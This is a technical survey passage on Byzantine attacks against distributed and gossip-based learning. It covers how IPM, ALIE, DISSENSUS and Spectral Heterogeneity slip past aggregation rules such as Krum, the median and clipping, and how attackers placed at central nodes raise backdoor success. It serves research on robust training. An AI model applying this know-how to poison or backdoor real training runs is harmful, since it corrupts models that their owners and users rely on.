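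The next table shows what such a rise does for an attacker who controls a fifth of a very large number of workers. It uses the same rough calculation as before, with all honest gradients at distance r from μ.

| r/‖μ‖ | Largest ε at which Krum returns the IPM message | Length of ALIE's shift at z = 1, relative to the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 11.9 | 10 |

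Krum's limit on z stays at about 1.3 throughout.

The rise is not universal. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the noise scale at checkpoints of two language models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and found different trends. Aach and colleagues also found that a poorly chosen learning rate can change the measured noise scale by nearly a factor of ten, which changes r/‖∇F‖ by a factor of about three.

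The spread of the honest gradients may also grow. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) moved language models away from their initial parameters in random directions, without training them, and found that gradient noise grew with the distance. If training has the same effect, ALIE's shift grows in absolute terms, while IPM's message shrinks with the gradient. IPM's message does not shrink to zero, however, because the mean of 20 honest gradients always contains noise of length about r/√20. Even at a minimum, −ε·μ is at least about 0.22·ε·r long and consists almost entirely of reversed noise.

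The ratio of gradient noise to gradient length can be too high for the defences' guarantees from the start of training. Krum's guarantee holds only while the gradient is long compared with its noise, and other rules' guarantees have similar conditions, according to *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021). *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) measured the ratio during the first 100 steps. For one distance-based rule and batches of 32, the condition held with one Byzantine worker but not with five. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a rule may still work when its condition fails.

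The false messages in DISSENSUS are proportional to the disagreement between the honest models. Each round of gradient steps adds some disagreement, u, in proportion to the learning rate, and the exchange that follows removes part of the total. In the four-worker network used to illustrate DISSENSUS, an exchange without an attack reduces the honest models' distances from their average to 0.25 of their previous values. Under attack, it reduces them only to 0.625 at ε = 0.5 and 0.925 at ε = 0.9. If each round's new disagreement is independent of the last, the total before an exchange settles at 1.03u without an attack, 1.28u at ε = 0.5 and 2.6u at ε = 0.9. At ε = 1 the exchange removes nothing, so the total reaches 10u after 100 rounds, and the false messages grow in proportion.

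With a defence in place, theory predicts the opposite trend. He and colleagues bound the consensus distance under ClippedGossip by a multiple of ζ²/(γ²·(T + 1)) after T rounds, and Gaucher and colleagues also obtain a bound proportional to 1/T for their methods. In Gaucher and colleagues' analysis the learning rate is of order 1/√T, so a longer run takes smaller steps and creates less disagreement in each round, which brings the false models closer to the honest ones.

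### An example with 10,000 coordinates

Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters. The true gradient is +0.01 or −0.01 in each coordinate, and honest gradients scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. There are 2,500 workers, 500 of them Byzantine. With 2,000 honest workers, the honest mean is almost exactly the true gradient. (With 20, it would be off by about 2.2, more than twice the gradient's length.)

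The true gradient has length √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1, and an honest gradient lies √(10,000 × 0.01) = 10 from it, so r/‖μ‖ = 10. The ALIE message here is μ − σ, with z = 1, the strength Baruch and colleagues used when a fifth of their workers were Byzantine.

| Message | Length | Distance from the honest mean | Distance from an honest gradient | Inner product with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
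| Honest mean | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Honest gradient | 10.05 | 10 | 14.1 | about 1 |
| IPM, ε = 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 10.1 | −0.1 |
| IPM, ε = 10 | 10 | 11 | 14.9 | −10 |
| ALIE, half the gradient's signs positive | 10.05 | 10 | 14.1 | 1 |
| ALIE, all signs positive | 9 | 10 | 14.1 | −9 |

A filter that discards messages far from the others keeps both IPM at ε = 0.1 and ALIE. The IPM message is closer to every honest gradient than the honest gradients are to each other, and the ALIE message is exactly as far from them as they are from each other. Krum adds up 1,998 squared distances for each message, and for a false message 499 of these are zero because the other copies are identical to it. The score is about 152,000 for an IPM message and 300,000 for an ALIE message, while honest gradients score at least 350,000. Krum picks the message with the lowest score, so it returns the false vector in both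 cases.

A filter that discards messages unusually close to the mean would catch IPM, whose messages lie at a distance of 1.1, while honest gradients lie at about 10. A length check would also catch it, since its messages have length 0.1, a hundredth of the usual length. But scaling all messages to the same length would make IPM much stronger, because −0.1·μ would become about −10·μ and a plain mean would then be −1.2·μ, which points backwards.

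ALIE can also fail a distance test. *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on the Heterogeneous Internet of Agents* (2025) tracked the distance of each update from the combined update over 50 rounds, and ALIE's distances were clearly larger or smaller than the honest ones. The paper proposes a rival attack, so showing ALIE's weaknesses helps its case, but the example gives the same result. The plain mean of all 2,500 messages in the example is μ − 0.2σ. An ALIE message lies 8 from it, and an honest gradient lies 10.2 from it. The two distances are equal at z = 1.3, and above that ALIE messages are farther from the mean than honest ones.

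### Which way the messages point

IPM's inner product with the honest mean is −ε·‖μ‖², which is negative for every positive ε. ALIE's can have either sign:

⟨μ, μ − z·σ⟩ = ‖μ‖² − z · Σ_k σ_k · μ_k

The inner product is 1 if half the gradient's coordinates are positive, because the sum cancels, and 1 − 10 = −9 if all are positive. It turns negative once more than 55% are positive. Baruch and colleagues add z·σ, while *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) subtracts it. The choice makes no difference when the signs are balanced. When all are positive, adding z·σ gives an inner product of +11, so the false message would point in the right direction.

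ALIE therefore need not point uphill. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) argues that ALIE's messages follow the honest direction closely, which makes the attack weak and explains why a plain mean does fairly well against it. In the example, though, the ALIE message with balanced signs is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, at 84 degrees. Honest gradients are at the same angle, so a server cannot tell the two apart by comparing directions.

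An attacker could also choose the sign of the shift separately in each coordinate, always opposite to the sign of the honest mean. The distances would stay the same, and the inner product would be −9 whatever the signs of the gradient. The attacker would need little knowledge to make the inner product negative. Twelve corrupted workers that averaged their own gradients would guess the sign correctly in about 63% of the coordinates, which would bring the inner product down to about −1.7.

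### What the server's step looks like

The next table gives each rule's output in the first round under IPM with ε = 0.1 and ALIE with z = 1. The last two columns give the length of the true gradient at which training would stall if the loss were bowl-shaped and the spread stayed constant.

| Rule | Output under IPM | Output under ALIE | Stalls under IPM at | Stalls under ALIE at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
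| Plain mean | 0.78·μ | μ − 0.2σ | 0 | 2 |
| Median | −0.1·μ | μ − 0.32σ | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Krum | −0.1·μ | μ − σ | 11.7 | 10 |

With a plain mean, IPM leaves 0.78 of the gradient, so the model still reaches the minimum, but more slowly. ALIE shifts every coordinate by 0.02, which is twice the size of the gradient in that coordinate. As a result, half the coordinates move in the wrong direction and the other half move three times as far as they should.

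To first order, the loss still falls as fast under ALIE as without an attack, because the inner product of μ − 0.2σ with μ is 1. The harm builds up over several rounds. Both ALIE and IPM accumulate bias over time, according to He and colleagues. Under Krum, for example, 100 rounds with an unchanged gradient would add up to a useful movement of 100, in units of the learning rate. If Krum returned a random honest gradient each time, the noise would also add up to only about 100, because it changes direction every round. ALIE's shift has length 10 and always points the same way, so it adds up to 1,000.

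As the model drifts, its gradient becomes positive in more coordinates, because the shift pushes every parameter in the positive direction. So even if half the signs were positive at first, the inner product eventually turns negative. The drift ends when the gradient is large enough to cancel the shift. Under Krum, this happens when the gradient reaches 0.1 in every coordinate, a length of 10.

IPM stalls under Krum when the honest gradient grows to a length of 11.7, because Krum then stops selecting the reversed vector. Under the median, both attacks stall at the same length because the same honest values limit both. The two attacks differ most under the plain mean, where a weak IPM attack does no lasting damage.

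### Why DISSENSUS is not in the example

The example uses a server, so all workers start each round from the same model and there is no disagreement for DISSENSUS to preserve.

DISSENSUS needs a separate model for each worker, a network linking the workers and a set of weights for the links. Suppose the same 2,500 workers are all linked to each other with equal weights, start from one model and each take a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1. Two honest models are then 1.41 apart. An honest worker's honest neighbours pull it towards the honest average with a strength of 0.8, and its Byzantine neighbours have a total weight of 0.2, so the false model lies 4·ε from the worker's own. At ε = 1, that is almost three times the distance to an honest model. To keep the false model no farther away than the honest ones, ε can be at most 0.35, which slows agreement by about a third.

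The inner product with the true gradient also reveals little about DISSENSUS. The false model pushes each worker further along its own noise, which is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. When the attack is equally strong on every worker, the pushes on different workers cancel out.

Gaucher and colleagues adapt IPM to a network by subtracting a multiple of the average honest model from the receiver's own. This pulls the receiver's model towards all zeros, which is not the same as moving it up the loss gradient.

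### Knowledge, and the assumptions in one table

Xie and colleagues assume an omniscient attacker for IPM, but the direction of the message hardly depends on the attacker's omniscience if all workers draw on the same data. In the example, the average of 12 corrupted workers' gradients has an error of length 2.9, nearly three times the length of the true gradient. But the error is spread over 10,000 coordinates, so it changes the inner product by only about 3%.

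ALIE needs only the corrupted workers' gradients under the same condition, but later papers often assume the attacker knows more. The 2026 paper on compressed communication assumes an attacker who knows every client's data, and *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* computes the spread from the honest workers' gradients. Their results apply to a stronger attacker than the one Baruch and colleagues described.

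In the next table, "defined" marks what is part of the attack's definition, and "proved" marks what follows from that definition by a calculation or a theorem. "Assumed" marks conditions that the attack's analysis relies on without proof, and "observed" marks experimental results.

| | IPM | ALIE | DISSENSUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | −ε·μ (defined) | μ_k + z·σ_k, or with a minus sign (defined) | x_i − (ε/δ_i)·P_i (defined) |
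| Size | proportional to the length of the honest mean (proved) | proportional to the honest spread (proved) | proportional to the pull of honest neighbours, divided by δ_i (proved) |
| Direction | against the honest mean (proved) | the same side in every coordinate, not always uphill (proved) | away from the honest neighbours (proved) |
| Knowledge | every honest gradient (assumed) | corrupted workers' own gradients (observed to suffice when all draw on the same data) | models of the receiver and its honest neighbours, and the weights (proved) |
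| Receivers | one server, one message (assumed) | one server, one message (assumed) | a different message for each neighbour (defined) |
| Goal | make the loss rise (observed) | lower accuracy or plant a backdoor (observed) | keep the models apart (observed) |
| Byzantine share | just under half in the theorems (proved) and in the original tests (observed) | 20% to 24% in the main tests (observed) | any weight above zero against plain gossip (proved) |

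The last cell for DISSENSUS applies only to plain gossip. For networks with a defence, Gaucher and colleagues prove a limit that holds for every attack. The limit depends on the Byzantine weight around an honest worker and on the algebraic connectivity of the honest network, which is small when a few weak links hold the network together. If twice the Byzantine weight is at least the algebraic connectivity, no method can guarantee, on every such network, that an exchange brings the honest workers closer to their original average.

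## How the shape of the network changes the attacks

In a network without a server, the damage depends on which workers are linked as well as on the content of the false messages. The links determine how quickly honest workers resolve a disagreement and how far a false message spreads.

### IPM and ALIE without a server

On a network the attacker has to build the messages of IPM and ALIE from models instead of gradients. He and colleagues adapted both attacks for their own tests. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Achieving Optimal Breakdown for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, use the formula shared by all three attacks, with the receiver's model as the starting point:

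x_false = x_i + ζ_i · a

Here a is again the direction of the attack, and ζ_i is its strength on worker i. For ALIE, a is σ, now the standard deviation of the honest workers' models in each coordinate. For IPM, a is −x̄, the negative of the average honest model.

Gaucher and colleagues compute x̄ and σ over all honest workers. An attacker who sees fewer models could compute them over only the target's honest neighbours, whose models DISSENSUS requires anyway. On a sparse network the two versions can differ a lot, because neighbours' models are more similar to each other than those of distant workers.

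When workers exchange models instead of sending gradients to a server, ALIE's σ is the disagreement between models rather than the spread of honest gradients. The squares of its entries add up to the consensus distance, so at a fixed strength, ALIE's push fades as the workers come to agree. IPM's push towards zero does not fade, because the norm of the average model does not shrink as they agree.

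Under plain gossip, the attacked worker moves to x_i + P_i + δ_i · ζ_i · a, where P_i is the pull of its honest neighbours. The direction a is the same for every worker, so inner-product manipulation and ALIE mostly move the whole network one way, unlike DISSENSUS.

### Why the attacker starts from the target's own model

In 2023, Farhadkhani and colleagues adapted the attacks by having the attackers send every honest worker the same vector, x̄ + a. Gaucher and colleagues later replaced x̄ with x_i to make clipping less likely.

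A clipping rule acts on the difference between a received model and the worker's own model, x_i. If the attacker starts from x_i, that difference is just the push. If it starts from the honest average, x̄, the difference also includes the worker's distance from x̄. Suppose this distance is 6, the attacker wants a push of length 2 at right angles to it, and the worker clips differences at length 3. The whole push gets through if the attacker starts from x_i, but starting from x̄ makes the difference about 6.3 long, so clipping cuts the push to about 0.95.

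| False message | Length of the difference | Push along a after clipping | Pull towards the honest average after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| x̄ + a | 6.3 | 0.95 | 2.85 |
| x_i + a | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The message that starts from the average of all honest models loses half its push, and most of what remains helps the worker by pulling it towards the other honest workers. A rule that discards the farthest models might drop the message. The difference is largest on sparse networks, where that average can be far from every model in a worker's neighbourhood.

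The price, as with DISSENSUS, is that neighbours who compare their messages could catch the attacker.

### Disagreement one exchange ahead

Gaucher and colleagues derive DISSENSUS by asking which push does the most damage at the next exchange. Let x be the list of all honest models, and let L be the matrix that turns it into the list of weighted differences between each worker and its honest neighbours:

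(L·x)_i = Σ_k W_ik · (x_i − x_k) = −P_i

L is the Laplacian of the honest network. An exchange under attack is then

x(new) = x − h·L·x + h·e

where e_i is the push on worker i and h is a step size. With h = 1 this is gossip averaging as described earlier, and a smaller h makes each exchange more cautious. Disagreement is the sum over all honest links of the weight times the squared difference, which equals ⟨x, L·x⟩. After the exchange it is

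D(new) = D(without the push) + 2h · ⟨L·(1 − hL)·x, e⟩ + h² · ⟨e, L·e⟩

For small h, the last term is negligible and (1 − hL)·x is nearly x, so a push of a given total length raises D most if it points along L·x. The entry of L·x for worker i is −P_i, which is the direction of the DISSENSUS attack.

The eigenvectors of L show what this does over time. Each is a pattern of differences across the workers, such as one group above the average and another below it, for which L·v = λ·v. An exchange with h = 1 keeps the pattern and multiplies its size by 1 − λ. Under DISSENSUS with strength ε, the factor is

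1 − (1 − ε)·λ

In one example network, six honest workers form two groups of three. The workers in each group are all linked to each other, and a single link joins worker 3 to worker 4. Each honest worker also has one Byzantine neighbour, and every link has weight 1/5. L then has three distinct positive eigenvalues.

| Pattern | λ | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group against group | 0.088 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1 | 1.04 |
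| Differences within a group | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1 | 1.30 |
| Workers 3 and 4 against their own groups | 0.912 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 1 | 1.46 |

After ten exchanges at ε = 0.5, only 3% of the differences within the groups remain, but 64% of the difference between the groups does, compared with 40% without an attack. Above ε = 1, DISSENSUS adds most to the patterns that gossip would remove fastest.

### Spectral Heterogeneity: many exchanges ahead

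Gaucher and colleagues' own attack, Spectral Heterogeneity, comes from the same calculation with a longer horizon. If s more exchanges follow the push, the term that contains it once becomes

2h · ⟨L·(1 − hL)^(2s+1)·x, e⟩

The best push now gives each pattern in x a weight of λ·(1 − hλ)^(2s+1). For the six workers with h = 1, the weights are as follows.

| Further exchanges | λ = 0.088 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.912 |
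|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.240 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.038 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.00003 | 0 |

DISSENSUS weights each pattern by λ alone, which matches the first row only when h is small. At h = 1 it is therefore only roughly the best choice even for the next exchange. After a few exchanges, the pattern with the smallest λ above zero outweighs everything else. It is called the Fiedler vector, v, and the signs of its entries split the network into the two parts with the weakest connection between them. Spectral Heterogeneity pushes only along it:

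e_i = ζ_i · v_i · Σ_j v_j · x_j

The attack pushes every worker on one side in one direction and every worker on the other side in the opposite direction. The next table compares the two attacks on the six workers when each worker's model has a single parameter and both attacks' pushes have the same total length.

| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 | Worker 5 | Worker 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
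| Model | 5 | 1 | 3 | −3 | −1 | −5 |
| DISSENSUS push (ε = 1) | 1.2 | −1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Spectral Heterogeneity push | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0.77 | −0.77 | −1.37 | −1.37 |

Worker 2 is below the rest of its group, so DISSENSUS pushes it further down, towards the other group. Spectral Heterogeneity pushes it up with the rest of its group.

| | D after the exchange | D after five more exchanges without a push |
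|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| DISSENSUS | 16.8 | 1.8 |
| Spectral Heterogeneity | 9.4 | 3.1 |

DISSENSUS does more damage at first, but gossip soon undoes nearly all of it unless the attacker repeats the attack in every exchange.

On a fully connected network with equal weights, every λ is the same, so the longer horizon gives no advantage. Spectral Heterogeneity also requires more knowledge than DISSENSUS, which uses only the models around its target. The Fiedler vector depends on every honest link, and the sum in the formula depends on every honest model. In Gaucher and colleagues' MNIST tests on two linked groups, Spectral Heterogeneity disrupted several defences more than DISSENSUS or ALIE did.

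### How many Byzantine neighbours a network can bear

The smallest λ above zero is the algebraic connectivity of the honest network, λ₂. From here on, every link counts as 1, which makes λ₂ for the six workers 0.44 instead of 0.088. Let f be the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest worker has. In these terms, the limit that Gaucher and colleagues prove for every method applies when

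2f ≥ λ₂

If workers ignored all messages, their distance from their original average would not change, so a method that cannot guarantee progress towards that average may be no better than not communicating.

The proof uses three groups of m workers. Each worker is linked to everyone else in its group and to k workers in each of the other two. One group is Byzantine, and the honest workers don't know which.

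1. Group 1 holds the model x. Group 2 also reports x, and group 3 reports something else. If group 2 is honest, the honest workers already agree, so their distance from the average is zero and group 1 must stay at x. Group 1 cannot tell this case from the one in which group 3 is honest, so it must stay at x there too.
2. Now groups 1 and 2 are honest and hold different models, x and y. The Byzantine group reports x to group 1 and y to group 2. By the first step, neither group may move, so they never get closer.

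If one honest group holds the value +1 and the other −1, each worker differs by 2 from k of its neighbours, so L multiplies this pattern by 2k. Gaucher and colleagues show that only the pattern in which all workers agree has a smaller eigenvalue, so λ₂ = 2k. Since f = k in this network, λ₂ = 2f, which is exactly at the limit.

The result does not depend on the group size m. With m = 100 and k = 1, every honest worker has 100 honest neighbours and a single Byzantine one, and the guarantee is still impossible. The false message in step 2 is the receiver's own model, which is what DISSENSUS sends at ε = 0. It does nothing against plain gossip, but it stops any method that passes step 1.

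On a fully connected network, λ₂ is the number of honest workers and f is the number of Byzantine ones, which gives the limit of one third mentioned earlier. The theorem describes the worst network for given values of f and λ₂, so a particular network may tolerate more. Gaucher and colleagues note that a proof based on another property of the network could show this.

They also deliberately chose a modest definition of progress. An older version of the problem requires the workers to agree on a weighted average of their starting models. Vaidya showed in 2014 that this takes at least (d + 2)·f + 1 workers for models with d parameters and f Byzantine workers in total. With a million parameters and one Byzantine worker, that is 1,000,003 workers.

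### CG+ and its replacement

Gaucher and colleagues' defences, like ClippedGossip, apply a robust rule to the differences x_j − x_i and add the result to the worker's own model. They differ in how a worker picks the clipping radius. In CG+, proposed in the 2024 preprint, each worker clips at the (f + 1)-th largest difference it receives. A worker can compute this radius without knowing who is honest, unlike the theoretical radius of ClippedGossip. The preprint gives a guarantee for CG+ whenever 2(f + 1) < λ₂, which is almost exactly the limit.

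A small example shows that this guarantee is false. Suppose 50 honest and 10 Byzantine workers are all linked to each other, so that λ₂ = 50 and 2(f + 1) = 22. One honest worker holds 1 and the other 49 hold 0, so the honest average is 0.02. The Byzantine workers send the value 1 to the 49. Each of the 49 then has eleven differences of length 1, so the eleventh largest is 1 and nothing is clipped. With the preprint's step size of 1/50, they all move to 11/50 = 0.22. The Byzantine workers send the value 2 to the remaining honest worker, which also moves to 0.22.

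The honest workers all reach the same value, 0.22, which is eleven times the correct value of 0.02. Their total squared distance from 0.02 rises from 0.98 to 2.0, well above the theorem's bound of 0.43. The proof wrongly bounds each worker's error by the sum of its f + 1 largest differences from other honest workers. For 49 of the honest workers this sum is 1, but the ten false pulls on each of them add up to 10.

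The version that Gaucher and colleagues published in 2025 replaces CG+ with CS+, which clips at the 2f-th largest difference. In the example, the twentieth largest difference is 0 for the 49 workers, so they stay where they are, and the total squared distance falls to 0.06.

The proof for CS+ uses the fact that at most f of the 2f longest differences are false, so at least f are honest. False messages add at most f times the radius to the error. Clipping a long honest difference adds at most its length minus the radius. Since at least f honest differences are clipped, the subtracted radii cancel the error from the false messages. The total error is therefore at most the combined length, before clipping, of the clipped honest differences, of which there are at most 2f. This gives a guarantee whenever 4f < λ₂.

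The same rule had already appeared in Gaucher and colleagues' *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, but with the stricter condition that f be at most λ₂/4 times the ratio of the smallest to the largest positive eigenvalue. This ratio is tiny on large sparse networks.

### Nearest-neighbour averaging

In nearest-neighbour averaging, each worker drops the f models farthest from its own and averages the rest. Farhadkhani and colleagues introduced it for fully connected networks, and Gaucher and colleagues extended it to sparse ones.

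Dropping a message can cause a larger error than clipping it. For every false difference the rule keeps, it drops an honest one at least as long. The worker loses the honest difference and may add an equally long false one in the opposite direction, so the error can be twice the length of the dropped honest differences. The guarantee for dropping requires 8f < λ₂.

The last column applies the conditions to the network from the MNIST tests, which has two groups of 13 honest workers. Each worker has links to 8 workers in the other group, so λ₂ = 16.

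| Rule | Guarantee if | Byzantine share on a fully connected network | Largest f when λ₂ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any rule | 2f < λ₂ | under 1/3 | 7 |
| CS+ | 4f < λ₂ | under 1/5 | 3 |
| Nearest-neighbour averaging | 8f < λ₂ | under 1/9 | 1 |
| ClippedGossip, theoretical radius | 8f < λ₂ | under 1/9 | 1 |

A version of CS+ that is given a list of the honest neighbours reaches the limit in the first row. It is an open question whether a practical rule can do so.

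The guarantees cover a single exchange. Repeated exchanges bring the honest workers to full agreement, but the attacker can shift their average a little each time. On the network with λ₂ = 16 and f = 2, one exchange with CS+ reduces the squared distance from the original average by at least 32%. After unlimited exchanges, the proven upper bound on the squared shift of the average is about 12 times the initial consensus distance.

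Byzantine workers can also stay silent to make their neighbours wait. Gaucher and colleagues let a worker proceed once at most f messages are missing, and show that this rule at most doubles the connectivity that the guarantee requires.

### Where the Byzantine workers sit

Both f and λ₂ depend on which workers are Byzantine, so an attacker who can choose its victims has another way to strengthen an attack. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, measure how good a choice is with a score called Byzantine Placement Influence:

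Φ_T = (1 / number of honest workers) · Σ_t Σ_i Σ_k (W^t)_ik

The sums run over rounds t from 1 to T, honest workers i and Byzantine workers k. The entry (W^t)_ik is the share of worker k's message that reaches worker i after t exchanges, so Φ_T is the average honest worker's total exposure over the run. Computing Φ_T requires only the network's weights W, not a training run.

Each column of W^t sums to 1, so any weight that does not reach honest workers goes back to Byzantine ones. A good placement therefore uses workers that give their own models little weight and are far from each other. The scores below are for T = 2 in the six-worker network, now without its extra Byzantine neighbours and with Metropolis–Hastings weights.

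| Corrupted workers | Φ_2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.28 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.56 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.65 |

Workers 3 and 4 have the most links, but they waste some of their influence on each other. Rankings that score each worker separately don't account for this.

Trying every possible set of workers is too slow on a large network, so Gabrielli and Tolomei build the set one worker at a time, each time adding the one that raises the score most. They then swap workers in and out until no single swap raises the score.

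They tested the result on MNIST with 50 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, over 30 rounds of plain gossip. They used two attacks, neither of which is among the three compared here. In the first, each Byzantine worker added a fixed bias to its own model. The bias was 64 times as long as the worker's first model and pointed in a random direction that all the Byzantine workers shared. In the second, a backdoor, the Byzantine workers trained on images with a small white square and the wrong label. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points and the share of images with the square that honest workers misclassified as the attacker wanted, over five runs.

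| Network | Accuracy loss, random placement | Most links | Highest score (with swaps) | Backdoor success, random placement | Highest score (with swaps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of tightly linked groups | 18.2 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 38.6% | 44.0% |
| Dragonfly (groups with more links between them) | 19.8 | 19.9 | 20.8 | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Scale-free (a few hubs) | 14.1 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 19.7% | 59.5% |
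| Communities of uneven size in links | 16.1 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 27.2% | 64.7% |
| Core and periphery | 13.1 | 19.3 | 20.8 | 17.0% | 60.6% |
| Random points, linked if close | 15.2 | 15.3 | 20.6 | 32.3% | 48.9% |

Placement matters little where all workers have similar positions. On the dragonfly network, the gain from using the score is one point, which is within the run-to-run uncertainty. Placement matters most on networks with a few central workers, and more for the backdoor than for the bias. Choosing the workers with the most links does nearly as well as using the score on networks with hubs, but no better than chance on the network of random points.

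The score assumes plain gossip, so Gabrielli and Tolomei also tried one robust rule, BALANCE. A worker using BALANCE accepts a neighbour's model only if its distance from the worker's own model is below a multiple of the own model's length. The multiple falls from 1.5 to 0.9 during training. They took two networks of 20 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, from the original evaluation of BALANCE and changed only which workers were Byzantine. This raised backdoor success from 39.2% to 99.8% on a random network and from 16.0% to 82.4% on a ring. In some runs the backdoor spread further under BALANCE than under plain averaging. A bias of strength 2.5 also did more damage from the new positions, and the gap kept growing over 300 rounds.

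These results cast doubt on robustness tests that place the attackers arbitrarily, as most tests on networks so far have done. The experiment did not include CS+, nearest-neighbour averaging or ClippedGossip, so it does not show how they would fare.

The score may carry over to the network versions of IPM and ALIE, because they too push every worker in the same direction, but it fits DISSENSUS less well, because that attack tries to keep workers apart. Corrupting worker 3 in the six-worker network splits the honest workers into two disconnected groups. The algebraic connectivity of the honest network, λ₂, is then zero, so no rule can guarantee progress, yet worker 3's score is only a fifth higher than worker 1's. A DISSENSUS attacker would do better to target the workers whose removal leaves the honest network with the lowest λ₂.

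## Defences that use past rounds and mix messages

The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan use only the current round's messages. IPM and ALIE exploit this, because a small error in the same direction every round does far more damage than random errors of the same size. Some newer defences average each worker's messages over time, which makes a repeated error easier to detect. Others average messages from different workers before applying an aggregation rule, which helps when the workers hold different data.

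### Why small pushes add up

Suppose 5 of 25 workers run ALIE and shift the server's median by 0.3σ in every coordinate. A single honest message differs from the true gradient by about σ in each coordinate, so the shift would not be noticeable in one round. The mean of the 20 honest messages also has noise of about 0.22σ, but the noise changes direction from round to round and partly cancels. After T rounds, the noise adds up to 0.22σ·√T and the shift to 0.3σ·T, if the gradient does not correct for them.

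| Rounds | Total shift | Total noise of the honest mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3σ | 0.22σ |
| 100 | 30σ | 2.2σ |
| 10,000 | 3,000σ | 22σ |

Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, tested whether ALIE depends on this accumulation. They trained on CIFAR-10 with identically distributed data and compared ALIE's shift in each round with its shift in the round before. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.94. The shifts stay similar without the attacker aiming for it, because each is a multiple of the honest spread, which changes slowly. When the researchers reversed the sign of the shift in every second round, training with the trimmed mean, which ordinary ALIE defeats, converged normally.

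If a server tracks which worker sent each message, it can average one worker's messages over 100 rounds. This reduces the honest noise in the average to 0.1σ, while a constant shift of 0.3σ stays at 0.3σ.

### The limit on rules without memory

Karimireddy and colleagues prove in their 2021 paper that forgetting has a price. Their theorem covers every method whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the messages within each round, which includes all the rules named above. If a share δ of the workers is Byzantine, some problem exists on which the method's final loss exceeds the minimum by at least the order of

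δσ² / μ_c

where μ_c measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The number of rounds doesn't appear in the bound, so longer training does not help.

An example with one parameter x and 1,000 workers shows why memory helps. In case A, 100 workers are Byzantine and every honest gradient is exactly x, so the minimum is at 0. In each round, about 50 of the Byzantine workers send x − 1 and the others send x. In case B, no worker is Byzantine, but each worker's gradient is x − 1 with probability 5% and x otherwise. The average gradient is then x − 0.05, so the minimum is at 0.05. The server receives the same mixture of messages in both cases, so without memory it must give the same answer in both, which is wrong by at least 0.025 in one of them. A server with memory could soon tell the cases apart, because in case A the x − 1 messages always come from the same 100 workers.

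The theorem has three limits:

- It needs at least 4·(1 + ln t) Byzantine workers for t rounds, or about 59 for a million rounds, so it does not formally cover the usual tests with 25 workers.
- The bound shrinks in proportion to σ², so a server without memory can still reduce the error by asking for larger batches.
- It concerns the worst problem for each method. Malinovsky and colleagues accordingly avoid claiming that every method without memory fails on every problem.

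Memory also stops helping if the attacker can corrupt different workers in every round, as Xie and colleagues allowed in their work on IPM. The lower bound then holds for all methods, because past messages no longer identify the attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore assume a fixed set of Byzantine workers and suggest registering all participants in advance. A project that anyone can join is more vulnerable, since an attacker could leave and return under a new name.

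### Worker momentum

The simplest way to add memory leaves the server's rule alone and changes what the workers send. Each honest worker keeps a running average of its gradients, called its momentum, and sends that instead of the latest gradient:

m_i(new) = (1 − β) · g_i + β · m_i(old)

The number β lies between 0 and 1. A gradient from k rounds ago has weight (1 − β)·βᵏ, so the average reaches back over roughly 1/(1 − β) rounds. If the noise is independent from round to round, the variance of m_i is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which gives

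spread of m_i = σ · √((1 − β)/(1 + β))

The spread eventually falls to 0.23σ for β = 0.9 and 0.07σ for β = 0.99. If each worker starts from a single gradient, the spread at β = 0.99 takes about 300 rounds to get close to its final level.

Momentum also changes how strong the attacks can be. The next table applies the earlier rough calculations for 25 workers, where r is again the typical distance of an honest gradient from the honest mean.

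| | β = 0 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE's shift at z = 1 | σ | 0.23σ | 0.07σ |
| IPM reverses the median where the gradient is below (5 Byzantine) | 0.31σ | 0.07σ | 0.02σ |
| IPM reverses the median where the gradient is below (11 Byzantine) | 1.21σ | 0.28σ | 0.09σ |
| IPM can get past Krum if r/‖μ‖ is above (5 Byzantine) | 0.8 | 3.5 | 11.3 |
| IPM can get past Krum if r/‖μ‖ is above (11 Byzantine) | 0.3 | 1.3 | 4.3 |

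The change can determine whether IPM succeeds. In the earlier language-model example, where r/‖μ‖ was 10, IPM with five Byzantine workers would still get past Krum at β = 0.9 but not at β = 0.99. As the gradient shrinks further, even β = 0.99 stops being enough to block the attack.

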